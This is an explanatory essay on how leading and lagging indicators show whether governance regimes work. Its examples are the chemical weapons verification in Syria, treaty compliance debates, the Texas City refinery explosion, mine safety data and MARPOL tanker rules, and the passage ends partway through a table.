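# Leading and lagging indicators of whether governance regimes are working

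## What the indicators measure and when a commitment counts

A governance regime is the rules, commitments and institutions that parties create to restrain or steer an activity. Examples include arms control treaties, safety rules for oil refineries, agreements to protect the ozone layer and AI companies' pledges about dangerous models. The people who run or study a regime can rarely observe directly whether it is working, so they rely on indicators such as the number of inspections in a year, the share of equipment that fails a test or the number of accidents. Some indicators change early enough for someone to act, while others change only after a failure.

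The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a regime can do well on one indicator despite a serious failure. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires each member state to declare and destroy its stocks, under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. This confirmation did not cover undeclared stocks, and UN News (2026) reported that the OPCW had been unable since 2014 to confirm that the declaration by Syria, which joined in 2013, was accurate or complete.

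The same split appears in the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. Yet 19 of 26 disputed issues in the declaration remained open, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors, given access by a new government, found dozens of undeclared munitions the same month, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. In August, inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*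 (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reported the destruction of a first missile in November.

Researchers who study regimes distinguish output, outcome and impact. Output is the rules and institutions a regime produces, which here are the treaty text, the inspectorate and the duty to declare. Outcome is the change in behaviour they cause, such as the destruction of declared stocks. Impact is the change in the underlying problem, which for this treaty is the possession and use of chemical weapons. The July 2023 announcement reported a good outcome but left the impact in Syria unknown, because the inspectors measured destruction against a list that the Syrian government had written.

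*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) makes similar distinctions under other names, separating implementation (adopting domestic rules), compliance (behaving as the agreement prescribes) and effectiveness (making a difference to the problem). Compliance is a looser concept than outcome, since a government can comply with a rule that didn't change its conduct. Full compliance doesn't guarantee an impact either. In an example from a footnote in *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), members of the International Whaling Convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

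Even a compliance rate is hard to calculate. Simmons points out that the denominator is unclear; occasions when a government could have broken a rule but didn't are mostly invisible. Researchers can get a cleaner figure by counting how often governments obey the rulings of international courts and panels. But governments that are ready to make concessions are also the most likely to submit to a ruling, so that figure probably overstates overall compliance.

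### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the failure a regime exists to prevent, early enough for someone to act. A lagging indicator registers a failure after it has occurred. Safety specialists disagree about where the line between them falls, and the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery intensified that dispute, so it helps to sort measures by where the information comes from as well.

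An activity measure records whether required work took place. Between March 2025 and May 2026, OPCW teams visited more than 20 locations in Syria and collected 19 samples, and those counts would be the same whatever the samples contained. A check result is what the work found. In this case, laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent in samples from deteriorated barrels under the soil. A failure in use is a breakdown revealed by an unplanned event in normal operation. The chemical attacks of 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, for which the OPCW's Executive Council later demanded an account from Syria, were failures in use. The disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area, which the Syrian army is investigating, was also a failure in use, even if the cylinders never hurt anyone.

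Whether a measure leads or lags also depends on how fast the people watching it can move. The lead time of an indicator is the time between its signal and the failure it warns of. The response time is the time people need to confirm the signal, decide what to do and make the response take effect. A signal is useful for prevention only if

lead time > time to confirm + time to decide + time to take effect.

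Syria's declaration fails this test badly. The OPCW's technical staff had been reporting gaps in it since 2014, about three years before the attacks of March 2017. The lead time is even shorter if one counts earlier uses of chemical weapons in the war. The Executive Council waited until July 2020 to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the treaty. This was the first formal penalty in this sequence, about seven years after the first warning and four years after the attacks. It changed little, and in May 2026 the OPCW still listed none of the required measures as complete. The fall of the government in December 2024 opened the sites to inspectors. The indicator was accurate throughout and kept the question open until someone could pursue it, but it did not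 prevent the attacks.

Some of this delay depends on design. Lead time starts when somebody sees the signal, and a yearly survey can delay that by most of a year. Parties can shorten the decision by agreeing beforehand what a given reading will trigger. They can also require less confirmation, but this leads to more false alarms.

### What a clean record can prove

If early signals are hard to use, it is tempting to judge a regime by whether the disaster has happened. For rare disasters this works poorly, and a short calculation shows how poorly. Suppose the disaster has the same probability *p* every year and the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest yearly risk still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

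(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For twenty years, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. Twenty years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14% a year, or one disaster every seven years on average. Lowering that limit to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a disaster.

A clean record is also poor evidence of improvement. If a regime halves the yearly risk from 4% to 2%, the chance of twenty clean years rises from 44% to 67%. Twenty clean years therefore tell us very little about whether the regime did anything, since there was a 44% chance of them without it.

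The calculation also assumes a constant risk. If maintenance is slipping or governments are losing interest, next year's risk is higher than the average of the past twenty years, and the clean record doesn't show the increase. Regulators of many similar sites can lower the limit by pooling their records. Fifty comparable plants with no major failure in twenty years give 1,000 plant-years and a limit of about 0.3% per plant per year. Pooling doesn't work for chemical weapons treaties, because there aren't enough comparable ones. Another option is to count precursor events, which are smaller failures or near misses that share causes with the major failure and happen more often.

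### Compliance and depth

People commonly judge treaties by counting violations rather than disasters, and governments do well on that measure. By the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had concluded that states generally keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of this description but rejected the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to write. If they mostly write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary, but neither will hold for a more demanding treaty.

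Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done damage. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and she counts mistakes. The counts are low in both districts, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Unless she controls for the difficulty of the music, the number of mistakes is a nearly useless measure of how good an orchestra is.

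A treaty's difficulty corresponds to its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, would have come down to 80 anyway, and accepts a cap of 78, it will report a cut of 22 units and perfect compliance, but the depth of its commitment is 2 units. A commitment is effective when it makes a party act differently from how it would have acted otherwise, so only those 2 units count.

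Nobody observes the 80. Downs and colleagues suggest two stand-ins, the situation when states signed and a projection of the trend before signing, and they concede that both are crude. The choice between them can matter a great deal. In the example above, the situation at signing gives a depth of 22, while a good projection gives one near 2.

Depth matters for enforcement because deeper treaties are more tempting to break. Downs and colleagues model two states that would each set tariffs at 100% if left alone, and that can agree to equal cuts. Each gains from the agreement but would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other side complies. Cheating is not worthwhile if the punishment costs more than the cheating earned. In outline the condition is

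*G* ≤ *B* × (δ + δ² + … + δ^*k*),

where *G* is the one-time gain from cheating, *B* is the benefit of the treaty that a cheater loses in each period of punishment, *k* is the number of such periods, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. As the tariff cuts get larger, *G* grows faster than *B*, so *k* has to grow too. With δ at 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only two periods of punishment to hold. Punishment that lasts for ever can support a cut of at most 37.19%, because the sum in brackets never exceeds 19. The exact figures belong to the model and to no real treaty, but the shape of the result is general enough: shallow agreements can survive on weak enforcement and deep ones cannot.

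Some evidence suggests that governments see it this way. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described work with two colleagues on fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or none beyond non-binding arbitration, and five had wording too vague to classify. Ten named specific sanctions, fines or other enforcement procedures. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two.

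That number is weaker support than it looks. To score depth, the researchers compared behaviour at signing with later published accounts of each agreement's impact, a measure that Downs himself calls "admittedly crude". It credits the treaty with changes that would have happened anyway, which is the error the orchestra story illustrates. The correlation also doesn't show whether sanctions made deep cooperation possible or whether governments that already meant to change a great deal were also willing to write sanctions down. It is still evidence against the idea that enforcement clauses are decorative and included at random.

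Downs also points out that the number of penalties imposed does not, by itself, show whether enforcement matters. Scholars who doubt the value of enforcement note that international bodies hardly ever punish anyone. But there would be no punishments if a deterrent worked perfectly, or if everybody ignored it because the treaty required nothing.

### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes set out the opposing position three years before the 1996 critique, and it answers much of that critique. They hold that nobody can establish the overall level of compliance with treaties empirically, so "states generally comply" and "states break treaties when it suits them" are both assumptions rather than findings. They prefer the first because it is plausible and useful. They attribute many violations to ambiguous treaty language, some governments' lack of staff or money, and the time that social and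 economic changes take, rather than to calculation. They therefore recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. In their view, a regime can tolerate lapses as long as overall compliance is acceptable. This approach became known as the managerial school.

Downs replies that ambiguity and lack of capacity are less innocent explanations than they appear. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and a government that lacks the capacity to carry out a treaty has often chosen to spend its money elsewhere. He also offers a rough test of whether ambiguity is accidental. If it is, governments should be keen to clear it up once someone notices, and should manage it fairly easily.

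Syria has been an example first of deliberate evasion and then of limited capacity. In May 2026, Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the finds confirmed that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). Twelve years of technical discussion had not ended that evasion. The new government inherited the same faulty declaration, and by 24 May it had not yet submitted its latest monthly report. But according to Syria's representative at the UN, it had facilitated 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW has listed the equipment, expertise and training the country lacks, which closely matches the managerial remedy. Because an incomplete declaration looks the same under either government, inspectors also need evidence of willingness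 to decide between sanctions and assistance. Access to sites is probably the best evidence they can get.

### Does ratification change behaviour?

The argument about depth concerns which treaties governments write, and a similar doubt applies to which governments join them. If only governments already willing to comply ratify a treaty, members will behave better than non-members even if membership changes no one's behavior. In that case, a count of ratifications will be a poor guide to what the treaty achieves.

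The best-known test concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of country-years and non-signatories in 76%. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. With other measured factors held constant, countries in those last four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The Fund's practice of urging members to drop their restrictions before they sign helps to explain this.

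Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Her statistical model accounts for unmeasured traits, such as commitment to liberal economic policy, that make a government more likely both to sign and to comply. After accounting for these traits, she concludes that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed both von Stein's logic and her statistics. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, because governments that intend to comply are the ones that sign, and signing gives them more reputation to lose when a crisis tempts them to renege. Early reform may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments clean up their policies in order to join. Von Stein had anticipated this objection. She argued that if governments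 were building a reputation, their conduct should not get worse after the year of signature, but it does. Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's estimator was inconsistent, meaning that more data would not bring it closer to the truth, and that her other modelling choices explained most of the gap between her estimate of 13 percentage points and the 27 points that Simmons had reported in 2000.

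They then tried to match each new signatory with a country that had not signed but had a similar history of restrictions and similar economic and political conditions. In the year after signature, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large. They found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the matched group they describe, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing. The early reformers may have been the ones without a match, in which case the estimate applies mainly to countries that signed before they had changed. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured traits, which was von Stein's original worry.

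On balance, the evidence suggests that the treaty has some constraining effect, of very uncertain size, on top of a good deal of selection. The ratification count is useful for forecasting which countries will restrict payments next year, even if the treaty only screens out countries likely to do so. Testing whether the treaty works requires measurements starting several years before signature, because a baseline taken on the day of signing would have missed most of the change in the Article VIII countries.

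## The Texas City refinery: low injury rates before an explosion

Industrial accidents often leave a fuller record of what people knew beforehand than treaties do, because investigators can collect a company's files and question its staff. After the explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, federal investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what the company and its regulator had been measuring.

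On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for over three hours without draining any. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid ran into the pipe at the top, relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them contractors working in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180.

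### What BP and the regulator counted

Before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average. The rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The official version used by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) leaves out deaths. BP's version included them but gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury, so one death in a workforce of 1,800 would add less than 0.06 to the rate. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. Managers reported their lowest injury rate ever in July of that year, two months after the first death.

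The official injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, in which safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. According to BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining, senior executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

OSHA also relied on injury rates to choose which sites to inspect, although it had recognised the problem years earlier. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report, OSHA noted that petrochemical plants had fewer injuries than the rest of manufacturing but could still suffer catastrophes, and it promised to take this into account when setting priorities. In 1992 a federal rule on process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases) came into force, and OSHA planned long, specialised inspections to enforce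 it. But during the 1990s the agency began to collect injury figures for individual sites, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks this probably shifted its priorities back towards injury rates.

From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors from OSHA carried out nine planned specialised inspections, none at an oil refinery. Texas City had one planned process safety inspection in those years, in 1998, under a local programme. In Britain, teams of specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's nine refineries. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million, which suggests that an earlier inspection would have found many violations.

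### Warnings in BP's other records

BP also counted losses of containment, in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels meant to hold it, and these rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If such leaks happen independently, a yearly count of this size typically varies by 20 or 25 by chance, so a rise of 208 was far too large to be due to chance. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. Staff had found thinning pipe there during maintenance but had not repaired it.

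Internal reviews also found serious safety problems. In August 2002 a study of the site warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 releases of oil and gas products in 2000 and 2001 and many overdue inspections. Auditors in September 2003 rated the condition of the equipment as poor and found that overdue safety actions stayed overdue. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The site's safety plan of 15 March 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

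The refinery kept little count of the most specific warnings. Over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of this tower's start-ups. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system. BP never recorded three of them in any of its databases, and it investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. The refinery's process safety group had planned to track how often units went outside their safe limits, but it had not started.

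BP had a lead time of 31 months between the 2002 study and the explosion. A full overhaul would have taken longer, and the five-year repair programme that managers proposed in 2003 dealt mostly with infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks rather than the process units. But fixing a gauge or moving a trailer would have taken much less time. Before the start-up, managers knew that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. In late 2004 BP's refining leadership also asked for a 25% budget cut at Texas City, and the head of the refinery got less than half of it restored. BP had enough time for several measures that would probably have saved lives, but it did not decide to take them.

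### Three remedies

At the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as CBS News reported. It also warned that people can become complacent as time passes without an accident, which is another reason to distrust a clean record.

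The Baker panel advised BP to develop both leading and lagging indicators of process safety and to make a significant part of refinery managers' pay depend on them. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that the most important measure the panel proposed was a single index of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries. The refinery had had numerous fires and several hundred losses of containment in the previous year, so there were many events to count.

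Britain's safety regulator had already taken up the problem after accidents in 2000 at another BP refinery, Grangemouth in Scotland. The Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) sets out a method called dual assurance. Each important control, such as maintenance or staff training, gets a lagging indicator of whether it achieved its purpose and at least one leading indicator of whether its essential parts are working. The method has six steps:

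1. Appoint someone to lead the work, and involve senior managers.
2. Choose which sites or plants to cover, and list what could go wrong there.
3. List the controls that prevent each accident, describe what success would look like for each control, and set a lagging indicator to show whether it is succeeding.
4. Pick out the parts of each control that matter most, and set leading indicators for them. Give each a tolerance, which is the reading at which senior managers must hear about it.
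5. Collect the data and present them simply, on a single sheet.
6. Review the results regularly, and every few years check that the indicators still cover the main risks.

The guide works through an example at a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. One danger is a leak from worn equipment, and the main control against it is inspection and maintenance. The lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from failed hoses, pumps, valves, tanks and similar parts. The leading indicators are the share of critical equipment that works properly when inspected and the share of repairs that staff finish on time. The guide rejects the share of inspections done on schedule, because inspection results are closer to the outcome managers want. It also rejects a count of fires from faulty electrical equipment, because such fires should be too rare for the count to be of much use.

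Managers can compare the paired indicators. If the leading indicators look good but leaks continue, the control probably doesn't work. If the leading indicators look bad but there are few leaks, the Health and Safety Executive infers that the leading indicators probably measure something too remote from the control. That second inference is risky because a plant can neglect its pipes for years before one fails, so the same pattern could be a genuine early warning.

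In the United States, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to write a standard on indicators together with the steelworkers' union. API published its Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. It arranges indicators in a pyramid of four tiers, with the rarest and most serious events at the top:

- Tier 1 counts leaks with serious consequences, such as a fire or an injury that keeps someone off work.
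- Tier 2 counts leaks with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure reaching its safe limit.
- Tier 4 measures how well a site does its safety work, for example how many inspections are overdue.

Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for public reporting, and tiers 3 and 4 mainly for a site's own use. The frequent events near the base are supposed to warn of the rare ones at the top. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, objects that the pyramid comes from research on ordinary workplace injuries, and that nobody has shown a proportional relationship for process accidents. Small leaks can still be informative without a fixed ratio, but a company can't multiply its tier 3 count by a constant to work out how likely an explosion is.

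### Hopkins's critique

In one passage, the Baker panel blamed BP's failure to see its process safety getting worse on its reliance on lagging rather than leading indicators. Hopkins thinks this diagnosis is wrong. An injury rate mostly reflects events such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. BP was measuring the wrong hazard, and a leading measure of that same hazard would have been no better. Texas City already had such a measure in its programme for observing how people behaved at work, to which staff reported 48,000 observations in 2004, but the programme rarely looked at process safety. The index that the panel recommended is itself a lagging measure, since it counts fires and leaks after they happen.

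Hopkins also found that the British guide classifies the same measures in different ways, depending on whether one follows its formal definition, most of its examples, or its distinction between inputs and outcomes. Safety alarms show the problem:

| Measure | Formal definition | Most examples | Inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms tested on schedule (activity measure) | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
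| Share of alarms that fail a test (check result) | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use (failure in use) | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

He sees little point in settling the matter. In his view, an indicator should show how well the controls are working, and it should count events frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. An industry can use its death rate, but a single refinery needs to count something more common. He would start with failures of controls in use and move back to earlier events only until he found some frequent enough to measure. His example is China's coal mines, where he put the toll at well over 10,000 deaths a year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

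A useful indicator counts events that are frequent enough to measure and share causes with the disaster. Injuries at Texas City were frequent enough but mostly had other causes. Leaks met both conditions, and BP recorded them but did not use them to manage safety. Other warnings are too unusual to track as a rate and should be investigated individually. Before the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, part of the plant became abnormally cold, and Hopkins argues that managers should have treated this as a warning.

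He supports tying pay to process safety but is wary of using activity measures to set it. A manager can, in good conscience, close more audit actions by closing them carelessly or train more people by shortening the course, whereas hiding a failed alarm takes some dishonesty.

At Texas City, the share of process safety actions that staff closed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the decline began after BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003, so the bonus seems to have had some effect. But investigators found staff ticking off safety checks that they had not done, so some of the actions counted in the earlier 95% may not have been completed. Failure counts were also incomplete because, according to the site's 2005 safety plan, people left some incidents unreported for fear of the consequences.

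### The replies

The journal *Safety Science* published the critique in 2009 with replies from academics and practitioners, which Mazri divides into two camps. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson kept the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about its meaning. For Kjellén, leading indicators track changes in an organisation that may raise or lower its risk, whether or not any control has failed. Dyreborg, like Hale, held that the same indicator can be leading or lagging depending on how people use it. Woods and Wreathall wanted to move on to more pressing questions, and Zwetsloot suggested asking whether indicators help an organisation to learn.

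Wreathall traced the terms to economics, where a leading indicator anticipates a turning point such as the start of a recession. Economists broadly agree on what a turning point is. In safety it could be a leak, the failure of a control or a change in management, and much of the disagreement over the terms comes from people choosing different turning points. According to Mazri, Hopkins sorted the definitions into two groups in *Reply to comments* (2009). Relative definitions separate leading from lagging indicators at the failure of a particular control, and absolute definitions separate them at the release of hazardous material. Hopkins found that people applied neither consistently.

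Defenders of the term "leading indicator" are right that managers need warning time, and dropping the word "leading" would not give them more. Much of the confusion over the term goes away if people first say which failure they want to predict. A count of leaks, for example, is a leading indicator of an explosion, even though it records leaks that have already happened.

### A test on American mines

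If the label depends on the failure in question, some measures that people call lagging should help predict worse events. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, tested this on 24,910 US mines from 2006 to 2017, using the reports that mines must file with the federal safety agency. They asked whether the number of injuries or near misses at a mine in one year predicted a fatal event there in the next. They counted each year in which a mine had any deaths as one fatal event, which turned 469 deaths into 413 events. This kept the 2010 disaster at Upper Big Branch, which killed 29 miners, from dominating the results.

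Their model, fitted separately for each type of incident, was

log odds of a fatal event in year *t* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (incidents in year *t* − 1) + *b*₂ × log(hours worked in year *t*).

The odds ratio, *e* raised to the power *b*₁, is the factor by which each additional incident multiplies the odds of a fatal event. It was 1.02 for injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, 1.04 for reportable injuries that did not, and 1.03 for near misses. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect.

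Ten more near misses multiply the odds of a fatal event by 1.03^10, or about 1.34. The 413 fatal events fell in at most 299,000 mine-years, so the average risk was about one in 700 a year, or somewhat higher if many mines were active for only part of the period. Raising one in 700 by a third gives about one in 520. That difference could help an inspector decide which of several thousand mines to visit first, though it wouldn't justify closing a mine.

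It is less clear that a rise in near misses at a given mine means it has become more dangerous. The model adjusts only for hours worked, and an underground coal mine may have more near misses and more deaths than a gravel pit every year. Nearly half the mines in the sample dug sand and gravel. The injury results also differ between studies. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, using data from 2000 to 2012, found that disabling injuries predicted fatal events but the other two types did not.

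Only near misses predicted fatal events in both studies, and the shared-cause test helps to explain why. The near misses that mines must report are events that could easily have killed someone, such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and hoist failures. Bellamy's 2015 study of 23,000 serious incidents, which Yorio and colleagues cite, found that minor incidents reveal the causes of major ones only within the same hazard category.

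A low count can even be a bad sign. Yorio and colleagues cite research on construction, commercial aviation and American states that found more deaths where people reported fewer injuries or incidents. One explanation is that people under pressure to show low numbers learn to keep quiet, much as the staff at Texas City did.

The mining study also tested whether fatal events predicted later near misses and injuries. In the year after a fatal event, reported near misses were 67% higher (a risk ratio of 1.67), while none of the three types of injury changed significantly. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should probably have risen too. The more likely explanation, which the researchers also favour, is that a death makes people more willing to report near misses. Reported near misses therefore came before fatal events and also rose after them, so they don't fit a strict division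 between leading and lagging indicators.

An inspector can't tell from the count alone whether a jump in reports reflects more danger or more candour. A measure that depends less on people's willingness to report can help. At Texas City, mechanical availability, the share of time equipment was fit to run, fell between 2002 and 2004, and by 2004 it was the lowest of 29 Gulf Coast refineries. That makes it hard to dismiss the rise in leaks as better reporting.

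## Two environmental treaties: oil tankers and the ozone layer

Environmental treaties often depend on reports from the companies and governments they restrain, which have even less reason to be candid than refinery staff. The rules on oil tankers and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, avoided this problem in different ways. Governments began checking tankers' compliance before any oil could reach the sea. The ozone treaty had no early check that worked, and a serious breach went on for about five years before scientists reported evidence of it in the atmosphere.

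### Why tankers discharged oil

An empty tanker returning from a delivery needs added weight, called ballast, to stay stable. Until the 1950s, crews filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others with seawater too. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before they reached port. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell puts the clinging oil at about 0.4% of the cargo. That is 400 tonnes a voyage for an average tanker and a million tonnes or more a year for the whole fleet, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

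Dumping was the cheapest way to get rid of the residue, and the shipping companies didn't pay for the dead seabirds or the oil on beaches. Governments first agreed to restrict it in 1954. The agreement banned ships from discharging water with more than 100 parts per million of oil within 50 miles of land (Crist, 2003, *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*). *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes the policies of those early decades as failed.

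The later treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, took effect for oil in 1983. In the form Mitchell describes, it set three limits on what a tanker could discharge:

- Within 50 miles of land, the water had to leave no visible trace of oil.
- Farther out, the ship could release at most 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole ballast voyage, it could release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

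Over a whole voyage, a tanker could discharge no more than 1/15,000 of a full cargo. If 0.4% of a full cargo clings to the tanks, the residue is 0.004 × 15,000 = 60 times that limit, so the crew has to keep more than 98% of it on board. Full compliance would have nearly ended pollution from these discharges.

But governments could rarely tell whether a captain had complied. They enforced the limits near the coast and per mile with aircraft and patrol ships, which had to be watching at the right moment. A pilot can see a sheen on the water but can't easily work out how many litres per mile produced it, and a slick found the next morning may not show which ship left it. Tracing spills is still a problem. *The problem of small-scale marine oil spills discharged by unattributable vessels* (Al-Kamzari, Carrick and Gray, 2025) reviews spills that nobody can trace to a ship, many of them from tankers.

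Even clear sightings of illegal discharges often led to no penalty. Only the country where a ship was registered could prosecute it for breaking the limit on oil discharged per mile, and countries with large shipping interests had little wish to regulate the industry.

The limit for the whole voyage was easier to check. A tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue on the way, and an inspector could see this in port. However, the inspections were the job of oil-exporting countries, which had less reason to do them than the countries with oil on their beaches. Inspectors also saw the tanks only after the discharge, so their findings could be used to punish a captain but not to prevent that discharge.

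### Moving the check to the shipyard and the port

MARPOL also required equipment that removed most of the reason to discharge oily water. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. In crude-oil washing, the crew cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of seawater, which leaves far less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

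An inspector can check a ship for a ballast tank years before anyone could catch the ship discharging oil. The country of registration, or a private classification society acting for it, surveys a new ship and issues a certificate. It then surveys the ship again every five years and at least once in between. Officials in any port can inspect the ship and, if the equipment is missing, detain it until it no longer threatens the sea. Detention costs the owner money immediately and doesn't depend on a court in another country.

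In the terms used for refineries, the number of inspections is an activity measure and the share of ships with the required tanks is a check result. The check result is a leading indicator of oil pollution because it reveals a violation while the ship is in the shipyard or docked. The response time is also short because the official who finds the violation can hold the ship.

Crist notes that some classification societies cut corners to win business and that many parts of the world lack strong port inspections. But running a tanker without the tanks is still harder than breaking a discharge limit, because the owner has to get past the builder, the surveyor and the officials at every port the ship visits, while a captain who exceeds the limit only has to avoid being seen for a few hours.

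### Mitchell's comparison

On cost alone, one would have expected better compliance with the discharge limits than with the equipment rules. Oil companies had helped propose the discharge limits and generally supported them, while most shipping countries opposed the equipment rules. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. The shipping countries accepted the equipment rules largely because the United States was pressing for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

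Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that compliance with the equipment rules was "dramatically higher" than compliance with the discharge limits, the opposite of what these costs would suggest. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and companies had strong economic reasons to break both. They had reason to break the discharge limits even though recovering oil could save money, perhaps because the recovered oil often belonged to the cargo owner, not the shipowner.

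Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. The equipment rules made violations easier to see, carried penalties that owners took seriously, and used inspection systems that governments already had. They also prevented violations, whereas the discharge limits could only deter them.

This comparison avoids the selection problem behind the dispute over the International Monetary Fund's rules. The same governments did well on one rule and badly on another, so a general willingness to comply can't explain the difference. The tanks were also expensive, so governments didn't meet the equipment rule just because it required little.

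Anyone can count the tankers that have segregated tanks, but most illegal discharges leave no record. The compliance rate for the discharge limits is therefore much less certain than the rate for equipment, and the exact size of the gap between them is uncertain too. Compliance with the equipment rules is probably still higher, since undetected discharges would only widen the gap.

### Does the equipment prove there is less oil in the sea?

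Mitchell's comparison measures behaviour, which is an outcome. The impact is the amount of oil that reaches the sea, and the equipment count is only indirect evidence of that. Crist quotes estimates by the US National Research Council of the oil that ships released in 1999 through routine operations, in tonnes:

| Source | Ships obeying MARPOL | Ships breaking MARPOL | Total |
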